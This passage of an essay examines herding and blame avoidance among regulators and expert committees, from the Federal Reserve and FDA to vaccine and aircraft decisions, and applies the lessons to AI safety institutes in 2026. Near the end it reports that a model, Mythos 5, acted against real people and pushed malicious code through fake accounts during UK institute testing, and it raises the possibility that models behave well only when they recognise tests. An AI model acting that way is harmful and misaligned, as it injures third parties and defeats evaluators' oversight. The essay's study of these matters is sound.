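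Iaryczower and colleagues built a model to find out which kind of silence was more common. In the model, some members are experts who always know what the economy needs. The rest have imperfect evidence, personally lean towards high or low rates, and want outsiders to mistake them for experts. Outsiders see only the committee's decision while the transcripts are secret, but see what each member recommended once they are public. Because outsiders never learn for certain what the right policy was, they judge each member partly by what the others said. People judging a safety body that warns about events far in the future would be in a similar position.

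The model compares the same kinds of members before and after 1993 to tell apart agreement that comes from similar evidence and agreement that members put on for the audience. Agreement for the audience was close to zero under secrecy. After 1993, it rose among governors but fell among regional presidents, and it varied a great deal from meeting to meeting.

The largest change was that members suppressed their personal leanings to look competent and unbiased. Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that the benefit of this outweighed the harm from conformity. Publication made correct recommendations more likely overall and during recessions, but less likely during booms. Someone who minded both kinds of mistake equally would have preferred publication throughout the period.

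The estimate depends on strong simplifications. Each recommendation counts as either for high rates or for low ones, and the model has to estimate which would have been correct. But the result suggests that a drop in dissent isn't always a loss of evidence. If one AI safety institute is known for its alarmism and another for its closeness to industry, an audience that can compare them might push both towards a fairer verdict.

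Regional presidents also have a local audience, because a board of directors drawn from the region appoints each of them, subject to the governors' approval. After 1993, presidents' recommendations became more sensitive to unemployment in their own districts. In the model's simulations for the public period, the chance that a typical president would disagree with the chairman fell from 29 per cent to zero as regional unemployment went from about 3 percentage points below the national rate to about 3 points above it. The simulations showed no such clear pattern under secrecy. These presidents seem to have been responding to local interests more than copying Greenspan, but anyone looking only at how often they agreed with him could easily have mistaken this for herding.

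### Dissent that moved or grew

Calomiris (2020) argues that members now settle embarrassing differences before the meeting. Governors cast 204 formal dissents between 1957 and 1993 but only four between 1994 and 2013, when regional presidents cast 72. Governors work in the same Washington buildings as the chairman, who used to visit each of them in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Governors would therefore find it easier than the presidents to argue in private.

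This may also be why voiced disagreement fell more among governors. If so, real dissent fell less than the transcripts suggest. Hansen and colleagues' results don't depend on this effect, however, because they become stronger when the analysis includes only regional presidents.

Other members exaggerated their differences. Iaryczower and colleagues found that members, especially regional presidents, sometimes contradicted what outsiders already expected the right policy to be, and did so more once the transcripts were public. Rülke and Tillmann examined the economic forecasts that committee members submit and found anti-herding in those for inflation, which were further from the consensus than honest differences of opinion would explain. The effect was stronger among members who did not have a vote at the time. Their forecasts can attract attention without affecting interest rates, so exaggerating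 carries little risk.

The theory is harder to test because it allows transparency to either increase or reduce conformity. Either finding would support it unless researchers had predicted which members would conform more and which less. Hansen and colleagues predicted that newcomers would be the ones to conform, and that prediction held in the policy debate.

### Comparing the two changes

The FDA's rule change altered what members knew when they voted, while their audience stayed the same. It shows that experts' verdicts depend on whether they can see other verdicts first, but not why. The Federal Reserve's change gave members a different audience without affecting their access to one another's views, so it is much better evidence that reputation matters. It is weaker evidence of herding in the strict sense, because members who stopped disagreeing with the chairman could have been hiding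 a bias, moving an argument elsewhere or pleasing a local board.

The two committees also differ in ways that make it risky to combine their results. FDA advisers are mostly experts with careers outside the agency, and each can vote against the others without answering to a chairman who has already announced his preference. Members of the Federal Reserve's committee work for the institution whose policy they are judging, and a public split can unsettle the markets they are trying to steer. A government AI institute is probably more like the Federal Reserve's committee in how much it depends on the people above it. But when it publishes a verdict after another institute has, it is in the same position as a late voter under the FDA's old rule.

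The missing experiment would have members keep voting in turn and change only whether the public learned how each one voted. If individual votes were hidden from the public, only members who had followed their colleagues to avoid blame would have a reason to stop. The FDA could have tried this on some committees in 2007, but nobody involved wanted to keep individual votes from the public.

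## What regulators' own decisions show

Unlike the FDA's outside advisers, who only make recommendations, regulators make the decisions and get the blame when one goes wrong. Their records are harder to interpret than the two committee experiments, because nobody hid other regulators' verdicts from them or gave them a new audience on a known date. Researchers have to look for other clues, such as what a regulator did when its own evidence changed or what its officials said they believed.

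### Companies that complain about half the mistakes

A company usually knows better than its regulator whether a decision about it was right, and it has no reason to complain about mistakes in its favour. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) models how this affects a regulator who wants to do a good job but also cares about her reputation. The economist George Hilton coined the phrase "minimal squawk" in 1972 for regulators who keep companies quiet in the hope of a job in the industry. Laws have since closed off most such jobs, so Leaver's regulator worries instead about what her professional peers and future employers outside the industry think of her.

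In the model, an electricity company's costs are low or high with equal probability, and only the company knows which. The regulator gets an imperfect signal of the costs, then either cuts the company's prices (the tough decision) or leaves them alone (the generous one). The tough decision is right if costs are low, and the generous one is right if they are high. Able regulators get more accurate signals than weak ones, and each regulator knows which kind she is. Before she decides, the company makes it known that it will publicise a tough decision that turns out to be wrong but say nothing about a generous one.

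Suppose able regulators read the costs correctly 90 per cent of the time and weak ones 60 per cent, half of all regulators are able, and the audience expects everyone to follow the evidence. If a regulator is tough, her reputation rises from 0.50 to 0.60 when the company stays silent, because that shows she was right, and falls to 0.20 when the company complains. If she is generous, her reputation stays at 0.50, because nobody finds out whether she was right.

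A weak regulator whose evidence points to low costs can therefore expect a reputation of 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.44 from being tough and 0.50 from being generous. An able one can expect 0.56 from being tough, so she welcomes the scrutiny. The weak regulator gains 0.06 in expected reputation by being generous, but cuts her chance of deciding correctly from 60 to 40 per cent. She does this only if she cares a great deal about her reputation.

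The bias also limits itself, because if weak regulators were always generous, any tough decision would prove that a regulator was able, and weak regulators would again want to be tough. With these numbers, even a weak regulator who cared only about her reputation would ignore evidence of low costs only about 13 per cent of the time.

This model has only one regulator, so it describes blame avoidance and not herding. The direction of the bias depends on who complains. If the company publicised only the mistakes that favoured it, weak regulators would become too tough, and if it publicised every mistake or none, decisions would be unbiased. An AI developer that protested at every false alarm but kept quiet about missed dangers could push a weak safety body towards clearing its models, while victims of an accident could push it the other way.

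### Electricity commissioners with longer terms

Leaver tested the model using data from 1982 to 1990 on 99 electricity companies in 39 American states. State commissions set prices that cover a company's operating costs and give it a fair return on its assets. The company can ask for a price review when its costs rise, but the commission has to decide whether to start one when they fall. A review makes the company's accounts public at a hearing, so outsiders can see whether the commission was right to start it, but they are unlikely to learn anything if the commission does nothing.

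The test uses differences in how long commissioners serve. A commissioner with a long term has more time in office to take satisfaction in a good decision, and her next job is further away. The squawk model therefore predicts that longer terms will bring more reviews when costs are falling. The rival theory, capture, holds that companies buy favourable decisions, and it predicts fewer reviews because a company and a corrupt commissioner have longer to build trust.

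Five of the states changed the length of their commissioners' terms during the period, and the average term in those states fell from 6.6 years to 4.8. The share of companies in those states that faced a new review fell from 64 per cent in 1982 to 5 per cent in 1990. In states that kept long terms throughout, it fell from 57 to 25 per cent. The fall was about 26 percentage points larger in the states that changed their terms. The squawk model predicts a difference in this direction, but with so few states the evidence is weak.

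Leaver's fuller analysis allows for differences between companies, commissions and states. Lengthening a commissioner's term from five years to six raised the chance of a review by about 6 percentage points on average. The increase was about 12 points for companies whose operating costs had fallen most, and there was no increase for those whose costs had risen most.

The official yearbooks did not consistently record who requested each review, so companies seeking higher prices might have requested some of the extra ones. To check this, Leaver looked at what households paid. Each extra year in regulators' terms was associated with a price about 0.07 cents per kilowatt-hour lower, which is hard to explain if companies were behind the reviews. She estimates the saving at about $20 a year for an average household. But she assumes that a household used nearly 31,000 kilowatt-hours a year, roughly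 three times what a typical American home used then, so the saving was probably closer to $6.

Longer-serving commissioners might also have started more reviews because they had learned how to. Leaver replies that reviews dropped as soon as states shortened terms, whereas a commission would lose its experience gradually. This answers the learning explanation well, but states chose when to shorten terms and may have changed other things about regulation at the same time.

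The results are strong evidence against the kind of capture Leaver modelled. They are less direct evidence that commissioners feared criticism, because she had no data on what companies said about them. For example, commissioners with short terms might have avoided reviews to please the governor who could reappoint them, which would produce much the same figures.

### Two supervisors for the same bank

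Most state-chartered American banks have both a state and a federal supervisor. The federal supervisor is either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Since the mid-1990s, state and federal examiners have taken turns, usually every 12 or 18 months. Each examination ends with a rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses this rotation to compare how the two kinds of examiner rated the same banks between 1996 and 2010. The schedule was fixed, so federal examiners were no more likely than state examiners to arrive when a bank was in trouble.

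Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. They made 62 per cent of all downgrades and 69 per cent of the more serious ones, to a rating of 3 or worse, but only 45 per cent of upgrades. On average, a bank's rating got worse when federal examiners visited and partly recovered when state examiners came back. The gap was widest for the management part of the rating, where examiners have the most room for judgement.

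The two sides kept reversing each other's ratings for 15 years, although they applied the same rules and shared their results. If each examiner had followed the one before, the ratings would have settled down. The difference in standards may be larger than the difference in ratings, because Agarwal and colleagues found signs that banks tidied up their accounts before federal visits.

The two supervisors had different concerns. State examiners were more lenient when the local economy was doing badly, and unemployment explained more of their leniency than any other factor. The regional presidents of the Federal Reserve showed a similar concern for local jobs once their recommendations became public. State agencies with less money and less-skilled staff were also more lenient. In a 2012 draft, Agarwal and colleagues partly blamed capture by the industry, but in the 2013 version they found no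 support for the idea that examiners were corrupt or hoping for jobs in banking.

States whose examiners were much more lenient than federal examiners had more bank failures, and banks with a wide gap between their state and federal ratings were more likely to get into severe trouble later. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that lenient examiners delayed repairs. If the federal examiners had adjusted their ratings to match the state examiners', this warning would have been lost.

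Supervisors keep these ratings confidential, however, so reporters could not ask why one examiner had contradicted another. The study shows that two regulators can disagree for years when they answer to different people and the public can't see their ratings, but it can't show that they would have done so in public.

### Dorn's argument about financial regulators

Examiners can disagree about a bank and still share a mistaken idea of what makes banks safe. Dorn argues in *Regulatory herding versus democratic diversity* that before the 2007 financial crisis, regulators in Europe and the United States thought about risk in much the same way, which let one business model spread through the industry. He thinks more variety among regulators would have been safer.

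Dorn separates "crowding", in which regulators reach similar decisions because they rely on the same information and methods, from "herding", in which they knowingly copy one another. Crowding is close to what economists call spurious herding. Dorn attributes herding to the history of financial regulation in Britain, which grew out of private clubs in the City of London and stayed outside party politics, so regulators took their cues mainly from one another and from the markets.

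Dorn argues from history and doesn't measure how much regulators copied one another. To show herding by his own definition, he would need cases where a regulator had reason to think differently but went along anyway. The long complacency before 2007 is equally consistent with crowding. He also hopes that closer democratic control would make regulators more varied, but politicians who answer to voters can herd too, as Europe's health ministers did in March 2021.

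### Europe suspends a vaccine

In early March 2021, Austria stopped using one batch of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine after a recipient died with blood clots. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Luxembourg had stopped using the same batch by 9 March, according to *EMA offers reassurance on AZ vaccine, while some European authorities pause* (Oakes, 2021). Denmark suspended the vaccine altogether on 11 March, and Norway and Iceland did the same.

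The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union, advised against suspending AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. It had received 30 reports of clots among nearly 5 million vaccinated people, no more than it would expect without the vaccine. The British regulator and Germany's vaccine regulator, the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, also told people to keep getting vaccinated. The institute's statement on Denmark's decision, *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021), found no evidence that the vaccine had caused the German cases and judged that its benefits outweighed the known risks.

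Four days later, on Monday 15 March, the institute recommended a suspension, and the German government agreed. Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *FAQ* (2021) gives the reasons. After about 1.6 million vaccinations, doctors had reported seven cases of an unusual clot in the veins of the brain together with a shortage of the cells that help blood clot, when the institute would have expected about one by chance. Three of the patients had died. The institute's outside experts agreed unanimously that the cases formed a pattern and that the vaccine might be the cause.

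New evidence explains much of this change of mind. If one case would be expected, the probability of seeing seven or more by chance is less than one in 10,000. The timing is slightly odd, though, because the institute says that the number of cases was still within the expected range on Friday and that two more arrived on Monday. If it already knew of the other five on Friday, the probability of seeing that many by chance was already only about one in 270. Perhaps some of the five were reported over the weekend, or doctors had not yet recognised them as the same condition. The suspensions elsewhere may also have made the institute look more closely. The German Federal Government's *COVID-19 vaccinations* mentions both the new cases and the halts in other countries when it explains why the institute reconsidered.

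France, Italy and Spain also suspended the vaccine on 15 March. Horowitz and Mueller (2021) describe Italy's decision in *Europe’s Vaccine Suspension May Be Driven as Much by Politics as Science*. Days earlier, the prime minister, Mario Draghi, had told Italians that there was no clear evidence against the vaccine. Then the German health minister telephoned his Italian counterpart, Roberto Speranza, to say that Germany was stopping. Speranza told Draghi that the public pressure would be unbearable if Italy alone went on using a vaccine that the rest of Europe thought too dangerous.

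The Italian medicines agency announced the suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine as a precaution in line with other European countries, according to The Local's *Italy suspends use of AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clot concerns* (2021). But the agency's director, Nicola Magrini, told a newspaper that the choice was "a political one". According to Reuters, he said that the vaccine was safe, that its benefits far outweighed its risks, and that Italy had stopped using it because other countries, including Germany and France, had.

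Researchers seldom get such direct evidence of what a regulator privately believes. By the signs that separate the four explanations, Italy's medicines agency seems to have followed other countries against its own assessment, to avoid standing alone. In an informational cascade, its director would have come to think that the vaccine was probably dangerous, and he did not. Blame avoidance that had nothing to do with other countries doesn't fit either, since he gave their decisions as the reason.

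However, the reputation at stake may have been the government's rather than the agency's, because the agency seems to have carried out the ministers' decision. Magrini also had his own reason to sound confident, because Italy hoped to resume using the vaccine within days.

The evidence on France and Spain is weaker. Horowitz and Mueller report that the French health minister had said a few days earlier that he saw no reason to suspend the vaccine, and that President Macron then had to choose between following Germany and being the exception. They also call Spain's main motive political, although Spain had a recent clotting case of its own. France could reasonably have learned something from Germany's seven cases, and nobody in France said publicly that the vaccine was safe and the suspension only political.

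Fear of being wrong alone was an obvious explanation for the suspensions at the time. In *Why Countries Around the World Are Suspending Use of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 Vaccine* (Park, 2021), Anna Durbin, a vaccine researcher at Johns Hopkins University, said that no country wanted to be the one that had kept using the vaccine if the side effects proved real, though she was guessing at other people's motives.

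A government could also have followed Germany for a more respectable reason. When a large neighbour stops using a vaccine, people elsewhere start to refuse it, and a short pause followed by a fresh endorsement might win them back. Some governments gave this defence the next day. Paul Offit, an American vaccine expert whom Park also quotes, expected a pause to have the opposite effect, because frightened people are hard to reassure.

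Health Policy Watch counted 17 countries that suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine at some point, so several EU members never did. Britain also kept using it, but may have had different evidence. It had given the vaccine mainly to older people, while most of the unusual clotting cases were in women under 50. Oakes (2021), in *EMA judges AstraZeneca vaccine safe after blood clot investigation*, reports that an EMA official thought this was the most likely reason Britain had seen fewer of them.

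The EMA finished its first review on 18 March. It concluded that the vaccine's benefits still outweighed its risks, but that a link with the rare clots was possible. Its head, Emer Cooke, said that each country now had to make its own decision, and after less than a week of unity, their policies diverged. Italy lifted its ban the next day, while French health authorities recommended the vaccine only for people over 55, according to Fedaiisf.

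On 7 April 2021, the EMA announced a "possible link" between AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine and rare blood clots, after examining 86 cases, 18 of them fatal, among about 25 million vaccinated people. Kahn (2021), in *Likely link seen between AstraZeneca COVID vaccine and rare blood clots*, reported that the agency thought the vaccine was probably the cause, which is stronger than the EMA's own wording. The EMA still advised countries to use the vaccine. Britain's vaccine committee recommended offering healthy adults under 30 a different one where possible.

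Germany's regulator had therefore detected a real danger, and the EMA had been right to say that the vaccine saved more people than it harmed. We can't tell from either fact whether Italy had good reasons for suspending the vaccine when it did. Scharfstein and Stein assume that it eventually becomes clear who was wrong, but here both sides could say that events had proved them right.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

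Aviation regulators moved even faster in March 2019. On 10 March, an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed shortly after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Another 737 MAX, flown by Indonesia's Lion Air, had crashed in October 2018, also shortly after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, was among the last major regulators to ground it.

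| Date in March 2019 | Regulators that grounded the aircraft | Position of the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | China, Indonesia | Tells other countries that the aircraft is still airworthy |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, Britain, the European Union and others | Sees no basis for grounding it |
| 13 March | Canada, then the United States | Orders the grounding, citing findings from the crash site and satellite data |

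Shared evidence could explain much of this. Every regulator knew that two nearly new aircraft of the same type had crashed in similar circumstances, and China gave that similarity as its reason. Some regulators may have needed less proof than others. A regulator that took a day longer to reach the same conclusion would look like a follower even if it had ignored the others' decisions.

Learning from other regulators is a weaker explanation for the decisions of 12 March. China had no special access to the wreckage or to the aircraft's design, so its decision told Britain and the EU little about what had gone wrong. Britain's regulator said it was acting as a precaution because it did not yet have enough information from the flight recorder. But other countries' decisions did change how a regulator would look if it let the aircraft fly and a third one crashed. Sharing the blame should matter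 in that situation, but no official is known to have admitted to that motive as Magrini did in Italy.

Politics may have influenced both China's regulator, which acted first, and the FAA, which acted last. China was in a trade dispute with the United States, and Boeing is one of America's largest exporters. The FAA also had its own earlier approval to defend, and Prendergast and Stole's model predicts that experienced judges will be slow to change their minds.

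The North American groundings are the best case for the view that regulators acted on new evidence. Canada's transport minister, Marc Garneau, said that satellite data received that morning showed a flight path similar to Lion Air's. The FAA cited the same kind of data and physical evidence from the crash site. Investigators later confirmed that the same automatic system had repeatedly pushed down the nose of both aircraft. But dozens of countries had already grounded the 737 MAX by then, and pressure on the last two holdouts rose as the evidence arrived, so the dates alone don't show whether the evidence or the pressure prompted their decisions.

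The FAA's resistance also shows that a lone dissenter is not necessarily the most honest judge. After the Lion Air crash, the agency's own analysts estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the fault. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Congress did not make the estimate public until December 2019, so when the FAA disagreed with the other regulators in March, it had seen more evidence of danger than they had.

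Regulators' earlier agreement that the 737 MAX was safe to fly did more damage. When the FAA certified the plane in 2017, other countries' regulators relied heavily on its work, as they usually do with a foreign aircraft. This avoids repeating the same tests, but it meant that approvals in many countries rested largely on the FAA's examination, and the FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing.

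Other regulators trusted the FAA less after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The FAA cleared a modified version to fly in November 2020. Canada and the EU did their own reviews and waited until January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023. The leading regulator's conspicuous failure seems to have made the others more independent, at least for this aircraft.

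### How often drug regulators agree

Both cases are famous because so many countries acted together. Regulators make thousands of other decisions that nobody outside the industry notices, and these give a better idea of how often regulators follow one another.

Staff of the American and European drug regulators compared their own decisions in *A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications 2014–2016* (Kashoki and colleagues, 2020). The agencies made the same approval decision on 91 to 98 per cent of 107 applications, depending on whether the study compared first or final decisions. When they differed, it was usually because they had drawn different conclusions about how well a drug worked from the same data, or because the company had sent them different data.

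This high rate of agreement does little to show whether the agencies copy each other. Companies send both agencies much the same trials and rarely apply for approval of a drug that has obviously failed. If each agency approved 95 per cent of applications at random, the two would still agree about 90 per cent of the time. The comparison did not measure whether the second agency changed its verdict after seeing the first one's.

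Withdrawals look very different. For *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) searched records worldwide for medicines withdrawn because of harmful effects between 1953 and 2013. Only 43 of the 462 (about 9 per cent) were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 (39 per cent) were withdrawn in just one country.

These figures exaggerate the disagreement, because many drugs were never sold in some countries, so regulators there couldn't withdraw them. Drugs were also less likely to be withdrawn in Africa than on other continents, which may reflect regulators' resources more than their opinions. Still, if regulators generally rushed to follow the first country to act, as they did with the vaccine and the aircraft, we would expect far fewer drugs to have been withdrawn in only one country.

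Publicity may account for part of the difference. In March 2021, newspapers were printing lists of the countries that had stopped using the AstraZeneca vaccine, so any minister who carried on could expect to be asked why. Few people would notice if a regulator kept an obscure painkiller on sale after a neighbouring country had withdrawn it. The vaccine and the 737 MAX were also unusual because regulators could suspend them within hours and reverse the decision later, which made it easy to follow other regulators. Nobody has measured how much each of these factors matters.

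## The incentives AI safety bodies work under

European governments suspended a vaccine within days of one another while newspapers were comparing them, but drug regulators working out of public view often decided independently. AI safety bodies could resemble either group. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, the pressure to herd depends on four conditions: an audience can reward or punish a body for how competent it looks, that audience sees the body's verdict, another body has already given its verdict, and events eventually show who was right. Most of the evidence on whether these conditions hold comes from the United States and Britain.

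### Developers can withhold their models

In both countries, developers voluntarily let safety bodies test unreleased models, so a developer could respond to a harsh verdict by withholding its next model. In September 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). This was the first time the institute had missed Anthropic's pre-release tests, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026).

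The evidence points to American policy, not a developer's revenge, as the reason for the interruption to the UK institute's access. The timing looks suspicious because on 4 August the institute had published a report on an earlier model, Mythos 5, which had acted against real people and organisations during one of its tests. But in September, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. In July, before the institute's report came out, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) had already described the administration as choosing which companies could use the two developers' new models. The evidence also shows that a foreign government can interrupt the institute's access.

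Developers have their own reasons to keep the tests going. Reich, a Stanford political philosopher, worked at the American institute from April 2024 to January 2025. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025), he said that outside testing lets a company claim it is "not grading our own homework" and may help protect it from liability after a disaster. As far as he knew, no company had left the voluntary arrangement by the time he left the institute. A developer that dropped a tester straight after a bad verdict would find it harder to claim that it was not grading its own homework.

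Unlike the reputational loss in Scharfstein and Stein's model, a loss of access can follow a warning whether or not the warning proves right. In the earlier example of lopsided blame, Institute B warned only when it was more than 77 per cent sure of danger. If B also lost access worth 2 units each time it warned, as much as the blame for a shared error, it would have to be 92 per cent sure. If the access were worth 3 units, B would gain nothing by warning even if it were certain of danger.

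B would suffer this consequence for issuing any warning, even one that agreed with every other institute, so the motive is blame avoidance, not herding.

### Governments control budgets and jobs

The American centre, CAISSI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Congress had never authorised or funded the institute Reich joined, so the Commerce Department paid for it with what he called "couch change" from its own budget. Reich was on loan from Stanford, and he thought one of his main qualifications was that he cost the government nothing.

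The centre's leaders have not lasted long. In April 2026, the administration appointed Collin Burns as director and removed him within days. The Washington Post's sources said that officials pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in dispute with the administration (Сизов, 2026, *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months without giving a reason (Collins, 2026, *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*). The head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, has since also served as the centre's acting director.

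In October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director (summarised in Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By November, ABC News had reported, citing two former officials, that the administration had asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

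All this is good evidence that politicians can remove the centre's leaders and change whom its staff answer to, but it isn't evidence that anyone lost a job over a verdict. Burns had hardly had time to issue one, and the reported objection was to his former employer.

The centre could also have to judge a model on which its superiors have already taken a position. In June, the Commerce Department issued an export order that effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. The department lifted the order by the end of the month, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he was satisfied with Anthropic's safety plans, according to Сизов. The centre belongs to the same department, so warning about those models after that would have meant contradicting its secretary. Staff in that position might worry much more about the secretary's opinion than about the UK institute's.

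Burns seems to have lost a government job because he had worked for a developer, which could give other former developer staff a reason to look tough on their old employer. This complicates the usual worry that testers who hope to work for a developer will go easy on it. A developer might also prefer to hire testers who find real flaws. Such suspicions need checking, because the results of Leaver's study of electricity commissioners went against the kind of capture she modelled. There seems to be no comparable study of AI testers' careers and verdicts.

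### Judges whom developers choose and pay

Several recent American proposals would make the developer the judge's customer. The state would license private organisations to check developers' safety measures, and each developer would typically choose one and pay it. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the proposals' progress. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire one of these organisations. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot scheme with up to five of them, while a similar bill failed in California.

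Supporters of private verification, such as Gillian Hadfield and Dean Ball, argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than government agencies do, and that competition would keep their standards current. AI Frontiers objects that a verifier paid by the company it judges has a financial reason to be lenient. A verifier that failed a model its rivals would have passed could lose the customer. This would discourage verifiers from being stricter than their rivals but not from being more lenient, because unusual leniency might attract customers.

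Standards could fall even if every verifier were honest. Suppose each of five verifiers wrongly passes a dangerous model 10 per cent of the time, that their errors are independent, and that the rules let a developer try them in turn until one approves the model. The chance that at least one passes it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. If the developer publishes only the successful certificate, outsiders will not know about any earlier rejections. These schemes are too new for anyone to know how verifiers would behave in practice, so this bias towards approval is a prediction.

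Independent evaluators depend on developers for evidence, and some also have ties to funders. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 model was new, Leicht pointed out that many prominent evaluators got money from the same sources as policy groups that campaigned for more evaluation. Reich told a San Francisco Bay Area audience that local AI safety organisations could usually be expected to have funding from one grant-maker, Open Philanthropy. Evaluators who share a funder might reach similar verdicts without copying one another, either because they all want to satisfy the funder or because it chose people who already thought alike.

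### A smaller audience for American verdicts

In June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Trump administration had told the American centre to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models could do. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) says the Journal cited several people familiar with the matter. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and in November ABC News still described the centre as no longer publishing its research. The halt may not have been complete, since the centre has published findings on GLM-5.2, which came out that month.

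The government has also kept its testing rules hidden. In June, President Trump told his staff to write tests of how well the most advanced American models could hack. A White House official said on 3 August that the tests were final but did not immediately explain what they would measure or how the government would report results, according to Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House had still not released the framework. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project had sued for the documents under freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

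The June executive order created a classified assessment of models' hacking abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the assessment for giving too much authority to one person, the director of the National Security Agency, who both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the government checks the result.

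If the public can't compare the American and British verdicts on AI safety, the American centre, CAISI, risks less embarrassment by disagreeing. State and federal bank examiners were in a similar position and contradicted each other's confidential ratings for 15 years, although they answered to different governments. Secrecy also makes it easier for CAISI's staff to change a finding to please the officials who control their jobs, because those officials can still see the findings but few outsiders would be able to notice the change.

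The UK institute publishes much of what it finds, so its mistakes are easier to see. Scharfstein and Stein's condition that an audience can tell who said what therefore fits the UK institute much better than the US centre, at least when that audience is the public.

### Who tests first

Politico reported on 24 September 2026 that the White House wanted American testers to see new models before the UK institute did. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models. "They're American companies", the official said, adding that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That seems inconsistent with the UK institute's earlier access to Anthropic's models, unless the administration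 had only recently begun to enforce the policy.

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before the Politico report. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, so American developers could again give the institute early access. According to a Reuters summary in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had immediately commented. The reversal allows developers to share their models but does not require them to.

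If the Americans tested a model before the British did, the two bodies would be in the same order as Institutes A and B. But B can only copy a verdict it knows about, and the Americans were no longer publishing theirs. The UK institute could learn the result if American officials shared it privately. It might also guess the result from the model's release, since the government had shown in June that it could force a model off the market. But the institute would learn little this way about what the American testers had found, and outsiders would find it hard to blame it for contradicting a verdict they had never seen.

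If only American testers can examine a model, they cannot herd, because they have no other institute to follow or share the blame with. They may still slant their verdict to please the White House, and nobody else can run a second test to catch their honest mistakes.

A safety body sometimes judges a model alongside the model's developer. On 23 October, Anthropic and the UK institute each published an analysis of how Mythos 5 had misbehaved in the institute's tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the institute's analysis independent. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both analyses found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but that they disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because developers had trained them better or because the models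 had realised they were being tested.

Publishing on the same day is a little like the FDA's simultaneous voting, although the two sides could have discussed their findings beforehand. Their agreement on some points may reflect shared evidence, since they were studying the same incident. Their disagreement is more informative, because the UK institute published an interpretation that differed from Anthropic's even though it needs the company's cooperation to test its models early. However, this disagreement was about causes, and it might be harder to contradict a developer about whether it should release a model.

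### Which verdicts later events can check

Whether events can show that an AI safety verdict was right depends on what the body said.

| Verdict | What could check it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The model can break into a certain kind of network | Other testers repeat the attack, or criminals carry one out | A failed repeat may mean only that the second tester was less skilled |
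| The model cannot do this | A single success would refute it | Years of failure would not prove that it was impossible |
| The model is safe to release | A serious accident after release | Harm may be rare, or investigators may not trace it to the model |
| The model is too dangerous to release | Serious harm, if the developer releases it anyway | If the developer withholds or repairs it, nobody learns what would have happened |
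| The model behaves well only because it recognises tests | Misbehaviour when it does not suspect a test | Continued good behaviour would also fit the view that training had worked |

Findings about what a model can do are the easiest to check, so a body that reports them honestly can build a track record. Judgements about how a model will behave are harder to check, as are warnings that people act on. A body that fears for its reputation could therefore report only on capabilities, even when its judgement about release would be more useful. Leicht noted that evaluators rarely recommended whether or how a developer should release a model, and he attributed this to their limited say in the decision. Concern for their reputations would also discourage evaluators from making such recommendations.

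Leicht thought that evaluators could also damage their own reputations by not saying whether a model should be released. If they publish alarming results and the model then causes no obvious harm, critics can accuse them of raising a false alarm, even if they never opposed the release. A clear recommendation would let outsiders check whether they had opposed it.

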